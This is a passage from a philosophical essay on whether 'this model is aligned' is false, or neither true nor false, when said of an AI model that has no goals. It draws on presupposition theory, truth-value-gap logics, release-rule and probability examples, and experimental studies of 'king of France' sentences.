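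Tiefensee and Wheeler are unconvinced. Some negative prefixes just mean "not", so lists of examples can't show what "impermissible" means. They also think the number 157 is irrelevant. "Iron is transitive" and "iron is intransitive" may both be false, but it doesn't follow that a verb such as "sneeze" can be neither. Error theorists would have to show that "permissible" and "impermissible" can both be false of actions, which are the things these words normally describe. Joaquin adds that the answer depends partly on the logic one assumes. If each word is equivalent to the negation of the other, and classical logic holds, the two are contradictories and the argument against error theory succeeds.

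Perl and Schroeder give a different reply. Suppose two moral philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong for Catherine to press a button, and an error theorist wants to reject both positions. Perl and Schroeder suggest that both positions presuppose something false, for example that there are objective moral standards. A presupposition normally survives negation, so "it is wrong" and "it isn't wrong" contain the same mistake. When the error theorist says "it isn't wrong", local accommodation gives the words a different meaning, which is true if there are no such standards.

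Wouter Kalf's doctoral thesis, *Moral Error Theory* (2013), accepts presupposition as a workable relation but recommends metaphysical entailment instead. As Streumer and Wodak report, Kalf's 2018 book defends a presuppositional theory on which "lying is impermissible" and its negation are both neither true nor false. Salinger reaches a similar result using Kratzer's theory, on which words such as "must" and "may" rely on a standard that ranks possible situations. Salinger treats this standard as undefined in ordinary moral talk.

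### From morality to alignment

Suppose one reviewer calls C aligned and another calls it misaligned. A third reviewer, who knows that C has no goals, can reject both claims. She can say, as Streumer and Wodak would, that the claims are contraries and both false. Or she can say, as Perl and Schroeder would, that both reviewers are relying on the same false presupposition. Both explanations are consistent with her verdict that C is neither, so we can't use the verdict to decide which is right.

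The first explanation is easier to defend for alignment than for morality. Whether an action can be neither permissible nor impermissible is controversial. But if "misaligned" means having conflicting goals, neither logic nor the meaning of the words requires every model to be either aligned or misaligned. Tiefensee and Wheeler leave open whether the objections to moral error theory extend to ordinary predicates, because theories of what such predicates mean face fewer constraints than theories of obligation and permission.

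One of Perl and Schroeder's arguments for a presupposition doesn't work for "aligned". They note that people can understand someone who says that killing isn't permissible and isn't impermissible either. But people are baffled if someone says that a pencil isn't present in China and isn't absent from China either, unless they take it as a theory that pencils have no location. Perl and Schroeder conclude that the moral claims have a presupposition that listeners can accommodate locally. "C isn't aligned, and it isn't misaligned either" is also easy to understand, but so is "the tea isn't hot, and it isn't cold either", which can be explained without a special presupposition.

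Their argument from words like "glad" is more useful. Someone can be sad that Mark used to drink diet soda but glad that he has stopped. But it makes no sense to be sad that he doesn't drink it now but glad that he has stopped, even for someone who is glad that he used to drink it. Gladness seems to concern only what "stopped" asserts, not what it presupposes. Similarly, "she's sorry that the model has goals, but glad that it's aligned" sounds fine, while "he's sorry that the model has no bad goals, but glad that it's aligned" sounds wrong, even if he is glad that it has goals. This is some evidence that "aligned", on the goal-based reading, presupposes goals. It doesn't show whether "this model is aligned" is true, false or neither when the model has none.

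Perl and Schroeder think a sentence with a presupposition expresses two propositions, one presupposed and one "at issue". For "C is aligned", the presupposed proposition could be that C has goals, which is false. The proposition at issue could be that all C's goals match what people want, which is vacuously true. According to Streumer and Wodak, the published version of this theory gives up the principle that either a sentence or its negation is true, but keeps the principle for propositions. So the sentence "C is aligned" might be neither true nor false, even though both propositions it expresses have a truth value.

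Streumer and Wodak object to treating such claims as neither true nor false. "The King of France is bald" ascribes a real property to someone who doesn't exist, whereas "Barack Obama has supernatural powers" ascribes a nonexistent property to a real person. They think there is a good case for calling the second sentence false and its negation true, and that the same goes for moral claims if error theory is right.

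The objection looks even stronger for Model C, because it lacks the property of being aligned, which Model A has. But the same reasoning would make "he has stopped smoking" false of a man who never smoked, and many theorists say the sentence is neither true nor false of him.

C's case also differs from moral error theory in scope. If error theory is right, no action is wrong, and the whole practice of making moral claims is mistaken. C's lack of goals affects only claims about C and models like it. People can still correctly call A aligned and B misaligned.

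### What would show a gap

To show that "C is aligned" is neither true nor false, a defender has to compare it with "C is not aligned", not with "C is misaligned". Saying that C is "neither aligned nor not aligned" isn't enough, though it may seem to be. Ariel Cohen thinks it is very natural to answer that the King of France is "neither bald nor not bald", since France has no king, and he takes a similar example from Strawson: "He neither cares nor doesn't care; he's dead."

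These sentences are hard to count as true on standard theories of truth-value gaps. If "C is aligned" and "C is not aligned" both lack a truth value, then on the simplest theories "C is neither aligned nor not aligned" lacks one too. Supervaluation, which Thomason applied to category mistakes, makes the "neither" sentence false because it makes "either C is aligned or C is not aligned" true.

Ariel Cohen uses an idea of Horn's to explain such sentences without truth-value gaps. Saying that the king is "not bald" can mean that he has hair, which is as false as saying that he is bald. The two claims are then contraries, so "neither" is correct. In the same way, "not aligned" can mean that C has goals that don't match ours, and it is then another contrary of "aligned".

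The defender therefore needs a "not" that only negates the sentence and attributes no goals to C. Even then, people who know that C has no goals might avoid saying "C is not aligned" only because it would mislead, as the official misled Claudius. But if they understood that "not aligned" doesn't mean "misaligned" and still said that neither "C is aligned" nor "C is not aligned" is true, that would be evidence of a gap.

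## Whether a gap differs in practice from a falsehood

"C is aligned" isn't true, whether it is false or has no truth value. Someone deciding whether to use Model C, the pharmacy model with no goals, may not care which. Michael Dummett based an argument against truth-value gaps on a similar thought.

### Dummett's argument

In "Truth" (1959), Dummett compared truth with winning a game. Suppose someone lists every permitted move in a game and sorts the final positions into two classes, but doesn't say which class the players are trying to reach. Rabern (2017) explains in *A bridge from semantic value to content* that this description leaves out something crucial. Similarly, sorting statements into "true", "false" and "neither" tells us little until we know why people make statements.

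Dummett argued that people make statements to rule out possibilities. If things turn out in a way the speaker ruled out, the statement is false, and otherwise it is true. A statement that isn't vague or ambiguous either rules out a given possibility or leaves it open, so he thought it "prima facie senseless" to call such a statement neither true nor false.

Suppose a developer tells a hospital manager that a model is aligned, and the manager later learns that it has no goals. The claim was false if it implied that the model had goals, and true if it didn't, as with "it has no goals that conflict with ours". We can't tell from Dummett's argument which the developer meant, but on that argument the claim was either true or false.

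*Against Truth-Value Gaps* (Glanzberg 2004) argues that an assertion succeeds if things are as the speaker describes them and fails if they aren't. It challenges anyone who believes in gaps to explain what third result there could be.

A bet can be made and then neither won nor lost. If two friends each bet $10 on opposite teams and rain stops the match, each takes back $10. Dummett considered and rejected a comparison between such bets and assertions, because nothing in ordinary assertion corresponds to getting the stake back.

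A contract about alignment could pay the developer a bonus if the model has good goals, fine the developer if the model has bad ones, and become void if the model has none. But the third outcome exists only because the two sides wrote a clause for it, so the contract is no evidence that ordinary claims about alignment work the same way.

The philosopher Scott Soames has a different explanation of how gaps could arise, which Glanzberg discusses. Suppose we introduce the word "smidget" with two rules: anyone four feet tall or shorter is a smidget, and anyone five feet tall or taller is not. Neither rule covers Mr. Smallman, who is four feet six. Soames concludes that "Mr. Smallman is a smidget" is neither true nor false. A standards body could define "aligned" just as incompletely, with one rule for models whose goals all match what people want, another for models with goals that conflict with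 what people want, and none for models like C.

Glanzberg accepts that a word's rules may be incomplete in this way, but he holds that when somebody uses the word to assert something, either the context completes the rules or the speaker asserts nothing. If an inspector wrote "aligned" on C's form under the incomplete standard, her colleagues would probably either work out what she meant or send the form back.

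### A difference in longer sentences

A defender of gaps can reply that a gap differs from a falsehood when the sentence is part of a longer one. Rabern illustrates this with "the King of France is bald" and Russell's paraphrase, "there is a unique King of France and he is bald". Neither is true, but the negation of the paraphrase is true, while the negation of the original arguably isn't. Similarly, "C has goals, and they all match ours" has a true negation, but if "C is aligned" has a truth-value gap, so does its ordinary negation.

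Dummett accepted that such pairs behave differently, but not that this shows an assertion can be anything other than correct or incorrect. He distinguished what people convey by asserting a sentence on its own (later, its "assertoric content") from what the sentence contributes to longer ones (later, its "ingredient sense"). A theory of "not" may need a third value to keep track of ingredient sense. But a developer who asserts "C is aligned" still makes the same kind of mistake as one who asserts "C has goals, and they all match ours".

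If Dummett is right, gaps are at most a device for working out the truth values of longer sentences. Timothy Williamson goes further and argues that gaps are incoherent.

### Williamson's argument

Williamson relies on two principles that the logician Alfred Tarski made famous. Applied to C, they are:

- **(T)** The claim that C is aligned is true if and only if C is aligned.
- **(F)** The claim that C is aligned is false if and only if C is not aligned.

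The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the claim that C is aligned is neither true nor false.
2. Then it is not true. (From 1)
3. So C is not aligned. (From 2 and T)
4. The claim is not false either. (From 1)
5. So it is not the case that C is not aligned. (From 4 and F)
6. Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other.

The argument doesn't apply to sentences that make no claim. Marques (2003), in *Bivalence and the Challenge of Truth-value Gaps*, summarizes it as showing that a problematic utterance either says nothing or can't be neither true nor false.

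Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, reply that the argument depends on what "not" means. They discuss a version that starts by supposing that neither "C is aligned" nor "C is not aligned" is true. But if "not" turns a gap into a truth, as it does when it rejects a presupposition, then "C is not aligned" is true. Someone who believes in gaps and uses "not" this way will therefore reject the argument's starting supposition.

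If "not" leaves a gap as a gap, Pelletier and Stainton keep one half of (T), "if the claim that C is aligned is true, then C is aligned", but reject the other half, "if C is aligned, then the claim that C is aligned is true". When "C is aligned" has a gap, the first part of the rejected conditional is neither true nor false, and the second part is false because the claim isn't true. Pelletier and Stainton leave open whether the whole conditional is then false or neither. Either way, it isn't true and the logic is consistent. The step from line 2 to line 3 fails because it needs this conditional.

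Many philosophers consider (T) basic to the idea of truth, so giving up part of it is a serious step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that category mistakes alone may not justify it, but that paradoxes such as the Liar ("this sentence is false") might. C seems an even weaker reason, since we can describe C fully without the word "aligned". But someone who has already given up (T) because of the Liar gives up little more by allowing a gap for C.

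Without (T), "Is C aligned?" and "Is it true that C is aligned?" are different questions. If "C is aligned" has a gap, the first has no correct yes-or-no answer, but the answer to the second is "no", because putting "it is true that" in front of a sentence with a gap produces a false sentence. The logician Dmitri Bochvar introduced an operator that does this in the 1930s, and Beaver and Krahmer (2001) describe it in *A Partial Account of Presupposition Projection*.

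### Three logics with gaps

A logic with gaps needs rules for "and", "or" and "if". The logician Stephen Kleene described two sets of them.

In weak Kleene logic, a sentence has no truth value if any of its parts lacks one. Beaver and Krahmer suggest thinking of the gap here as nonsense, which makes any sentence containing it nonsense too.

In strong Kleene logic, a compound sentence has a truth value whenever the parts that have truth values are enough to determine it. For example, "A is aligned or C is aligned" is true, because A is aligned and an "or" sentence needs only one true part. The table shows the results when at least one part has a gap.

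| First part | Second part | First and second | First or second | If first, then second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Neither | Neither | True | Neither |
| False | Neither | False | Neither | True |
| Neither | True | Neither | True | True |
| Neither | False | False | Neither | Neither |
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

In weak Kleene logic, every result in this table would be "neither".

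Supervaluation, which Thomason applied to category mistakes, fills the gap in every possible way and checks whether the answer changes. If "C is aligned" is the only sentence with a gap, there are just two ways to fill it:

| Sentence | Counting "C is aligned" as true | Counting it as false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "C is aligned or it is not" | True | True | True |
| "If C has goals, it is aligned" | True | True | True |
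| "Every model on the list is aligned" (A and C) | True | False | Neither |

The next table compares the three logics with the view that "C is aligned" is simply false. In the table, "Every model on the list is aligned" means "A is aligned and C is aligned". "If" has its usual meaning in logic textbooks, so a conditional with a false first part is true.

| Sentence | Weak Kleene | Strong Kleene | Supervaluation | No gap: "C is aligned" is false |
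|---|---|---|---|---|
| "C is aligned or it is not" | Neither | Neither | True | True |
| "If C has goals, it is aligned" | Neither | True | True | True |
| "Every model on the list is aligned" | Neither | Neither | Neither | False |

People often reason from the premise "C is aligned or it is not." A manager might say, "Either it's aligned, and we can sell it, or it isn't, and we'll retrain it." In both Kleene logics, the premise isn't true. Supervaluation makes it true, even though neither half of it is true.

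The sentence "If C has goals, it is aligned" doesn't presuppose that C has goals, so weak Kleene logic is wrong to give it a gap. Beaver and Krahmer make the same objection with "If Mary is sad, then Bill regrets that Mary is sad", which doesn't presuppose that Mary is sad.

Strong Kleene logic and supervaluation make "if C has goals, it is aligned" true only because C has no goals. They make "if C has goals, it is misaligned" true for the same reason, so a developer can't learn from either sentence what C would be like with goals. *Indicative conditionals* defends a different account, on which a conditional has the same truth value as its second part unless its first part is false. Since "C has goals" is false, that account doesn't automatically make either sentence true. But this dispute is about the meaning of "if", and it would arise even if "C is aligned" were plainly false.

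All three logics give "every model on the list is aligned" a gap, while the view without gaps makes it false. Somebody who wants every model on the list to be aligned should reject the list in either case. If we add Model B, whose goals conflict with what people want, the sentence becomes false in strong Kleene logic and under supervaluation, because one misaligned model is enough to make it false. It still has a gap in weak Kleene logic, which also gives a gap to "at least one model on the list is aligned", even though Model A is aligned.

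Strong Kleene logic also has a problem, since the presuppositions it predicts are sometimes too weak. People take Beaver and Krahmer's example "If Bill regrets that Mary is sad, then he'll soothe her" to presuppose that Mary is sad, but the logic predicts that it presupposes only that either Mary is sad or Bill will soothe her. Similarly, the logic makes "if C is aligned, the pharmacy will save money" true whenever the pharmacy will save money, even though C has no goals.

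In 1975 the linguist Stanley Peters proposed a system that avoids this by working from left to right. The second part of a sentence matters only if the first part has a truth value. "If C is aligned, the pharmacy will save money" then has a gap, while "if C has goals, it is aligned" is still true. But the result now also depends on the order of a list, which no inspector would want. "B is aligned and C is aligned" is false, while "C is aligned and B is aligned" has a gap.

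### Two release rules

Suppose a company wants a rule for releasing models, and "misaligned" means having goals that conflict with what people want. It could adopt either of these:

- Release a model only if it is aligned.
- Release a model unless it is misaligned.

Both rules let the company release A and make it withhold B, but they differ on C. The first rule requires "C is aligned" to be true, which it isn't, so the company must withhold C. The second blocks a release only if "C is misaligned" is true, which it isn't either, so the company can release C. Neither result depends on whether these claims are false or have a gap.

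The company therefore has to decide what to do with models that have no goals, and theories of presupposition don't settle this. A pharmacy that needs a model to keep looking for missing medicines has a reason to prefer the first rule, while the second suits a company that mainly worries about models working against their users. But neither rule requires testing what C does, and the second would let the company release a version of C that recommends the wrong doses.

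The difference between a gap and a falsehood matters when a rule uses "not aligned" instead of "misaligned". The table adds a third rule with this wording.

| Rule | A (good goals) | B (conflicting goals) | C, if "C is aligned" is false | C, if it has a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release only if aligned | Release | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Release unless misaligned | Release | Withhold | Release | Release |
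| Release unless not aligned | Release | Withhold | Withhold | **Release** |

If "C is aligned" is false, "C is not aligned" is true, and the third rule blocks C. If "C is aligned" has a gap and "not" preserves it, "C is not aligned" isn't true, so the company may release C. If "not" instead rejects the presupposition, "C is not aligned" is true and the rule blocks C. The company could dispute which reading of "not" applies.

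Database designers face a similar choice. In SQL, a standard language for databases, comparing an empty field with a number gives the result "unknown". A search leaves out records with this result because it returns only those for which its condition is true. But a check on new records normally lets them in, because it rejects only those for which its condition is false. "Unknown" in SQL usually stands for missing information and not for a truth-value gap, but programmers still have to know whether a rule accepts only true results or unknown ones too.

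### Sixty per cent or eighty-six?

Suppose researchers think there is a 60% chance that a new model has goals that match what people want, a 10% chance that it has goals that conflict with what people want, and a 30% chance that it has no goals. How confident should they be that it is aligned?

If the claim is false of a model without goals, the answer is 60%. If the claim is neither true nor false of such a model, there are two reasonable answers. The chance that the claim is true is still 60%. But the researchers could also set aside the cases in which the question doesn't arise, as the friends do with their bet when rain stops the match. The chance that the model has goals is 70%, so the second answer is 60 divided by 70, or about 86%.

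Betting shows where the two numbers come from. Imagine 100 such models, 60 with matching goals, 10 with conflicting goals and 30 with none. For each model, someone sells a ticket that pays $100 if the model has matching goals. If the other tickets pay nothing, a fair price is $60. But if buyers get their money back when a model has no goals, only 70 tickets count. Of those, 60 pay out, so the fair price is $6,000 divided by 70, or about $86.

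| How the researchers treat a model with no goals | Confidence in "it is aligned" | Confidence in "it is not aligned" |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | 60% | 40% |
| The question doesn't arise, so they set the case aside | about 86% | about 14% |
| The claim is vacuously true | 90% | 10% |

If the company releases a model only when researchers are at least 80% confident that it is aligned, the company will withhold this model on the first view and release it on the second. The researchers could agree about everything the model might be and still disagree about whether it meets the threshold.

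Evidence also affects the two figures differently. If a test shows that the model has goals but gives no evidence about whether they are good, the 60% rises to 86%. The 86% doesn't change, because it was already calculated on the assumption that the model has goals. If the test shows that the model has no goals, the 60% falls to zero, and on the second view there is no longer any figure.

The 86% figure doesn't reflect how likely it is that a model has no goals. Suppose a second model has a 6% chance of matching goals, a 1% chance of conflicting goals and a 93% chance of no goals. Setting aside the last case again gives about 86%, because 6 divided by 7 equals 60 divided by 70. A pharmacy that needs a model to pursue its aims should much prefer the first model, but it couldn't tell the two apart from the 86% figures alone.

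The 60% figure can mislead too. Suppose the pharmacy expects to gain $1,000 a month from a model with matching goals, lose $4,000 from one with conflicting goals, and gain $100 from one with no goals. For the first model, the average result is $600 − $400 + $30, a gain of $230. A manager who hears "60% aligned" and assumes that the other 40% means conflicting goals will expect to lose $1,000 and turn down a model worth having. A manager who hears "86% aligned" and makes the same assumption about the other 14% will expect to gain about $286, a slight overestimate.

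If the pharmacy has all three probabilities, it can calculate its average gain without deciding whether "aligned" is false of a model without goals or neither true nor false. For this purpose, Russell was right that the choice is purely verbal. The choice matters when people have only the word to rely on, as with a rule containing the words "not aligned" or an unexplained percentage. A form with separate questions about whether a model has goals and whether any of them conflict with what people want would avoid the problem.

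## How people judge sentences whose presuppositions fail

Strawson's case for truth-value gaps relied on people's reluctance to call "the King of France is wise" either true or false. In 1964 he called this reluctance squeamishness, but conceded that "the Exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" seemed plainly false to him.

If one sentence lacks a truth value because there is no king, the other should lack one too. Defenders of truth-value gaps have therefore tried to explain why people hesitate over some of these sentences and simply reject others. Their explanations matter for Model C, the pharmacy model with no goals, because people might judge "C is aligned" to be false even if it has no truth value. Their judgment would then be weak evidence that the sentence is false.

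### What the sentence is about

Strawson thought people's reactions depend on what a sentence is about, which he called its topic. "The king of France is bald" is about the king, so it has nothing to describe. The other sentence is about the Exhibition. It attributes a royal visit to the Exhibition, and it is false because no such visit took place.

An earlier question can change the topic of a sentence. Suppose someone asks for examples of famous living people who are bald and gets the reply "the king of France is bald". Strawson thought this reply was false, because the question makes bald celebrities the topic and the king isn't one of them.

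Von Fintel's *Would you Believe It?* (2004) rejects this explanation. Abrusán and Szendrői (2013), in *Experimenting with the king of France*, discuss one of his counterexamples, in which someone says "let me tell you about my friend, the king of France" and adds "I had breakfast with him this morning". The second remark still seems false, even though the speaker has announced the king as the topic.

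### What a listener could check

"The king of France is sitting in that chair" also seems false, although it begins with the king. In *Existence Presuppositions and Background Knowledge* (1993), Peter Lasersohn argued that listeners set aside their knowledge that France has no king and ask whether the sentence could be true given everything else they know. It couldn't, because they can see that the chair is empty or that somebody else is in it. But nothing else they know rules out a bald French king, so they hesitate to call "the king of France is bald" true or false.

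Von Fintel noticed that people also reject some sentences without having the relevant knowledge. "The king of France is on a state visit to Australia this week" seems false even to people who have no idea who is visiting Australia. Perhaps people can reject the sentence as long as they could check it by looking into what is happening in Australia.

He proposed a rule for when people reject a sentence whose presupposition they believe to be false. Holton (2005), in *Presupposition and Empty Names*, sets it out as a series of changes to the listener's beliefs:

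1. Remove the belief that the presupposition is false.
2. Remove every belief that contradicts the presupposition.
3. Remove every belief that the listener holds only because the presupposition is false. But keep such a belief if one could establish it by examining some existing thing that is salient in the conversation, without also showing that the presupposition is false.
4. Add the presupposition.
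5. Add everything that follows logically.

The listener then rejects the sentence as false if it is false in every situation that fits the revised beliefs.

Holton explains why the third step is complicated. Suppose you have examined every existing king and concluded that no king is bald. If you kept this belief after adding the belief that France has a king, "the king of France is bald" would come out false, but the sentence is supposed to leave people squeamish. If you removed every belief of this kind, you would also lose the belief that the king of France isn't in Australia. The third step therefore lets you keep what you could learn by examining Australia. Its final condition stops you from examining France, finding no king there, and rejecting every sentence about him.

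The rule is about what people would believe if they came to think France had a king, which can differ from what would be true if France had one. In Holton's example, the empty chair might be the French throne. If France had a king, he might well be sitting in it. But someone who sees the chair is empty and is then persuaded that France has a king will still deny that he is in it.

Von Fintel holds that a sentence people reject may still lack a truth value. He points out that a listener can answer the Exhibition sentence with "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea France was still a monarchy." This suggests that the sentence presupposes that France has a king, even though it seems false.

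### The question being answered

Schoubye (2009), in *Descriptions, truth value intuitions, and questions*, objects that people reject some sentences they couldn't check in this way. "The king of France ate his dog last night" seems more clearly false than "the king of France walked his dog last night", but there is no dog to examine in either case. Thalmann (2025), in *Not so squeamish, Your Majesty*, repeats another of Schoubye's examples, "The King of France wants to steal your car". This also seems false, although nobody can examine the desires of a man who doesn't exist.

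Schoubye argues that listeners judge a remark as an answer to a question, which may be unspoken. In Thalmann's summary, people who ask a question mainly want it settled, so an answer with a false presupposition is as useless to them as a false answer, and they reject both. Listeners are squeamish when the remark, true or false, couldn't settle the question, because the speaker then seems uncooperative. Schoubye concludes that these judgements of falsity often have little to do with what the sentences mean, and takes this as a reason to prefer the view that "the king of France" presupposes a king.

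Stephen Yablo, in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, looks instead at what a sentence adds to its presupposition.

### Three sentences about Model C

These explanations make different predictions about C. The table assumes that the listener knows C has no goals, that C's name isn't on the list, and that all three sentences presuppose that C has goals.

| Explanation | "C is aligned" | "C is on the list of aligned models" | "C wants to deceive you" |
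|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (Strawson) | Seems false, unless the topic is C's goals | Seems false | Seems false |
| What the listener knows (Lasersohn) | Squeamish | Seems false, if the listener has seen the list | Squeamish |
| What one could check (von Fintel) | Squeamish | Seems false | Squeamish |
| The question (Schoubye) | Depends on the question | Seems false, if the question is which models are listed | Seems false, if the question is whether C is a threat |

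On Strawson's explanation, all three sentences are normally about C, and C exists. The missing goals are part of what the speaker says about C, just as the royal visit is part of what the speaker says about the Exhibition.

To apply von Fintel's rule to "C is aligned", the listener drops the belief that C has no goals and adds the belief that it has some. The remaining beliefs don't settle whether those goals match what people want. Examining C wouldn't help, because it would also show that C has no goals, which the third step doesn't allow. But the listener can look for C's name on a list without learning anything about its goals, so people should reject the second sentence with confidence.

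The rule seems to give the wrong prediction for "C wants to deceive you". Pretending that C has goals leaves open whether deceiving you is one of them, so the rule predicts squeamishness. Yet someone who knows that C has no goals would surely answer "no, it doesn't". This resembles Schoubye's example of the king who wants to steal your car. A defender of the rule could reply that "C wants to deceive you" asserts, rather than presupposes, that C has a goal. The sentence would then be simply false, and the rule wouldn't apply.

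On Schoubye's account, "C is aligned" can seem false in one conversation and odd in another. If a hospital manager asks which of three models are aligned, "C is aligned" is a wrong answer, and anyone who knows that C has no goals will reject it. If she asks what C's goals are like, she presupposes that C has some. No description of C's goals can answer her question because there are none, so people will probably hesitate to call the same sentence true or false.

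### A quiz about the king of France

Abrusán and Szendrői tested such predictions with a trivia quiz. Thirty-two native English speakers answered "true", "false" or "can't say" to 253 sentences. Most were ordinary facts and falsehoods, such as "Paul McCartney was a member of The Beatles". The other 88 combined eight phrases that refer to nothing, including "the Pope's wife" and "the coral reefs of Brighton", with eleven kinds of sentence.

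The table gives one example of each main kind, with the results for all eight phrases. Nicolas Sarkozy was a recent French president, and Carla Bruni is his wife.

| Sentence | False | Can't say | Negation: true | Negation: can't say | Negation: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The king of France is bald" | 77.8% | 19.1% | 21.3% | 33.9% | 44.9% |
| "The king of France is on a state visit to Australia this week" | 79.5% | 18.9% | 45.6% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
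| "The king of France is married to Carla Bruni" | 92.4% | 4.9% | 71.8% | 9.7% | 18.5% |
| "The king of France, he called Sarkozy last night" | 78.8% | 17.0% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 27.1% |
| "Sarkozy, he called the king of France last night" | 83.9% | 12.7% | 64.9% | 19.5% | 15.7% |

Strawson's standard example of a sentence without a truth value is in the first row, and people called it false more than three quarters of the time, which counts against his view. Abrusán and Szendrői found no significant differences among the positive sentences, or between them and the ordinary falsehoods in the quiz.

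The negations are harder to explain. If "the king of France is bald" is simply false, we would expect people to call "the king of France isn't bald" true, but only 21.3% of answers were "true". The share rose to 45.6% for negations like the one about Australia, which people could check in principle, and to 71.8% for those like the one about Carla Bruni, where most people already knew the relevant fact. The topic mattered too, since people called more negations true when the sentence began with Sarkozy than when it began with the king. Abrusán and Szendrői think the main factor is whether people can check a sentence, and that the topic matters because people think of checking it first.

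They also argue that the results don't refute any of the main theories of phrases like "the king of France":

- A follower of Russell can say that "the king of France isn't bald" is ambiguous, and that people often hear it as claiming that there is a king with hair.
- A follower of Strawson can say that people pressed "false" to reject a sentence, without meaning that it was false as opposed to lacking a truth value.
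- A follower of Stalnaker can say that the negation is true, but that people hesitate to accept it because it takes a king for granted.

Some people may share Strawson's reaction. Seven participants chose "can't say" for at least three of the eight sentences like "the king of France is bald", and they called such sentences false only half the time. But Abrusán and Szendrői selected these participants by their answers to the same sentences, which partly explains the low figure.

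Thalmann criticises the quiz because "can't say" seems out of place in a test of knowledge. The quiz also lacked a comparison with sentences that other experiments had already shown to produce gaps, so it is hard to tell whether people would have used "can't say" to report a gap.

For alignment, the negated sentences in the experiment are more useful than the affirmative ones. If we asked people only about "C is aligned", most might call it false, but we would learn little from that. Many of them might also call "C isn't aligned" false, because they take it to mean that C has bad goals.

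### Triangles, clouds and a sliding scale

Thalmann ran two experiments in German, each with 24 people. Participants read a sentence, looked at a picture of symbols, and moved a slider between "completely false" and "completely true". The middle was labelled "neither completely true nor completely false".

The experiments compared three ways a phrase with "the" can go wrong. One is a missing referent, as in "the triangle is to the left of the square" when the picture contains no triangle. Another is a uniqueness failure, as in "the cloud is to the left of the sign" when there are two clouds, because "the cloud" suggests there is only one.

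The third problem is homogeneity failure, which happens when a predicate is true of some members of a group but not others. If half the triangles are to the left of the square, neither "the triangles are to the left of the square" nor "the triangles aren't to the left of the square" seems true. Earlier experiments by Manuel Križ and Emmanuel Chemla found that people describe such sentences as neither true nor false, so Thalmann could use these sentences as the comparison that the quiz lacked.

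In the first experiment, the sentences contained the word "directly", and the instructions may have encouraged people to check only the neighbouring squares of a grid. Thalmann removed both the word and the grid for the second. If −2 is completely false and 2 is completely true, adding up the coefficients that Thalmann reports for the second experiment gives these average ratings:

| Sentence | Picture | Average rating |
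|---|---|---|
| "The triangle is to the left of the square" | The triangle is on the left | 1.9 |
| The same | The triangle is somewhere else | −1.8 |
| The same | There is no triangle | −1.8 |
| "The cloud is to the left of the sign" | There are two clouds | 0.7 |
| "The triangles are to the left of the square" | Some are and some aren't | 0.4 |
| "Some of the half-moons are to the right of the anchor" | All of them are | 0.6 |

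People treated a missing triangle the same as a triangle in the wrong place, and their ratings varied very little. They rated uniqueness and homogeneity failures between true and false, and those ratings varied more. Thalmann had predicted the greater variation, reasoning that squeamish people are unsure how to answer.

On Russell's theory, a sentence should be false if the referent is missing or if there is a second cloud. On the theory in most textbooks, it should be neither true nor false in both cases. The results fit neither theory, and Thalmann thinks they best support Elizabeth Coppock and David Beaver's proposal that "the" presupposes that there is at most one thing of the relevant kind, but not that there is at least one. One of their examples is "I don't know whether iguanas have hearts, but is that the heart?" This sounds fine, although the speaker doesn't take for granted that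 there is a heart. The same question about "the bone" sounds odd, because an animal with any bones has many.

The results are less decisive about von Fintel's rule. Every sentence in the second experiment located one symbol relative to another, so people could always check it against the picture, and the rule also predicts that they will reject sentences about missing triangles. Thalmann answers that people wouldn't all apply such a rule every time, so their ratings should have varied more. In another test, the picture showed two signs above some clouds, and the sentence was "the clouds are under the sign". People who ignored the extra sign could have called this true, but the average was again near the middle, which is some evidence against the rule. However, the experiment included no sentences like "the king of France is bald", which give people nothing to check and are supposed to make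 them squeamish.

A rating near the middle doesn't prove that a sentence lacks a truth value. The sentence "some of the half-moons are to the right of the anchor" also got a middling rating when all of them were, though many philosophers would call it true but misleading. Some linguists think such sentences are neither true nor false, so the example isn't conclusive. An average near the middle can also result from some people choosing "true" and others choosing "false".

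Word order made no difference in either experiment, which counts against Strawson's explanation. But Abrusán and Szendrői found a clear effect of topic only in negated sentences, and Thalmann's sentences had no negations.

### No goals and mixed goals

Thalmann's results suggest that "this model is aligned" is more likely to be neither true nor false when the model has mixed goals than when it has none. For example, a hypothetical Model D might work to get customers their medicines but also to sell them the most expensive product.

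"D's goal matches ours" has a uniqueness failure because D has two goals. "D's goals match ours" has a homogeneity failure because only one of them matches. "C's goal matches ours" has a missing referent because C has no goal. If people judge these sentences as they judged the ones about clouds and triangles, they will call the sentence about C false and place the two about D somewhere between true and false.

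Križ's observation about hesitant replies supports the comparison for D. If Adam has written only some of the books, one can answer "Adam has written the books" with a long, doubtful "weeell", but that answer is odd after "Adam has stopped smoking" if Adam never smoked. Similarly, "Weeell, one of them does" is a natural reply to "D's goals match ours", but "weeell" would be a strange reply to "C's goals match ours".

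Križ also doubts that homogeneity is an ordinary presupposition. "If the subjects are asleep, the study can start" doesn't suggest that either all of them are asleep or none are. Likewise, "if the model's goals match ours, we can release it" doesn't suggest that the goals all match or all fail to match. So "D's goals match ours" could be neither true nor false even if "aligned" presupposes nothing.

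None of these sentences contains the word "aligned". "Partly" seems a good answer to "is D aligned?" and a bad one to "is C aligned?", so the difference between the two models may carry over. But both experiments tested phrases that are supposed to refer to something, such as "the king of France" and "the triangle". In "C is aligned", the name "C" does refer to a model, so the sentence is more like "Adam has stopped smoking".

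Thalmann and Andrea Matticchio have used the same slider to study "stop" and "again". They put these words into longer sentences, such as Thalmann's (2026) example "Peter is certain that Jan canoed again". People's ratings varied more when the presupposition failed than when it held. So even if people confidently reject sentences about missing triangles, they may be less sure about a word like "aligned" when its presupposition fails. But these longer sentences report what somebody is certain of, so they are an imperfect guide to the simple claim "C is aligned".

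Researchers could test this directly by describing Models A, B, C and D to people and asking them to rate both "this model is aligned" and "this model isn't aligned". They should state plainly that C has no goals, and tell half the participants that "not aligned" doesn't mean "misaligned". If those participants rated "C is aligned" as false and "C isn't aligned" as true, ordinary usage would give little support to a truth-value gap. If they rated both sentences near the middle of the scale, that would be some evidence for a gap.

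## Reading the claim as one about something else

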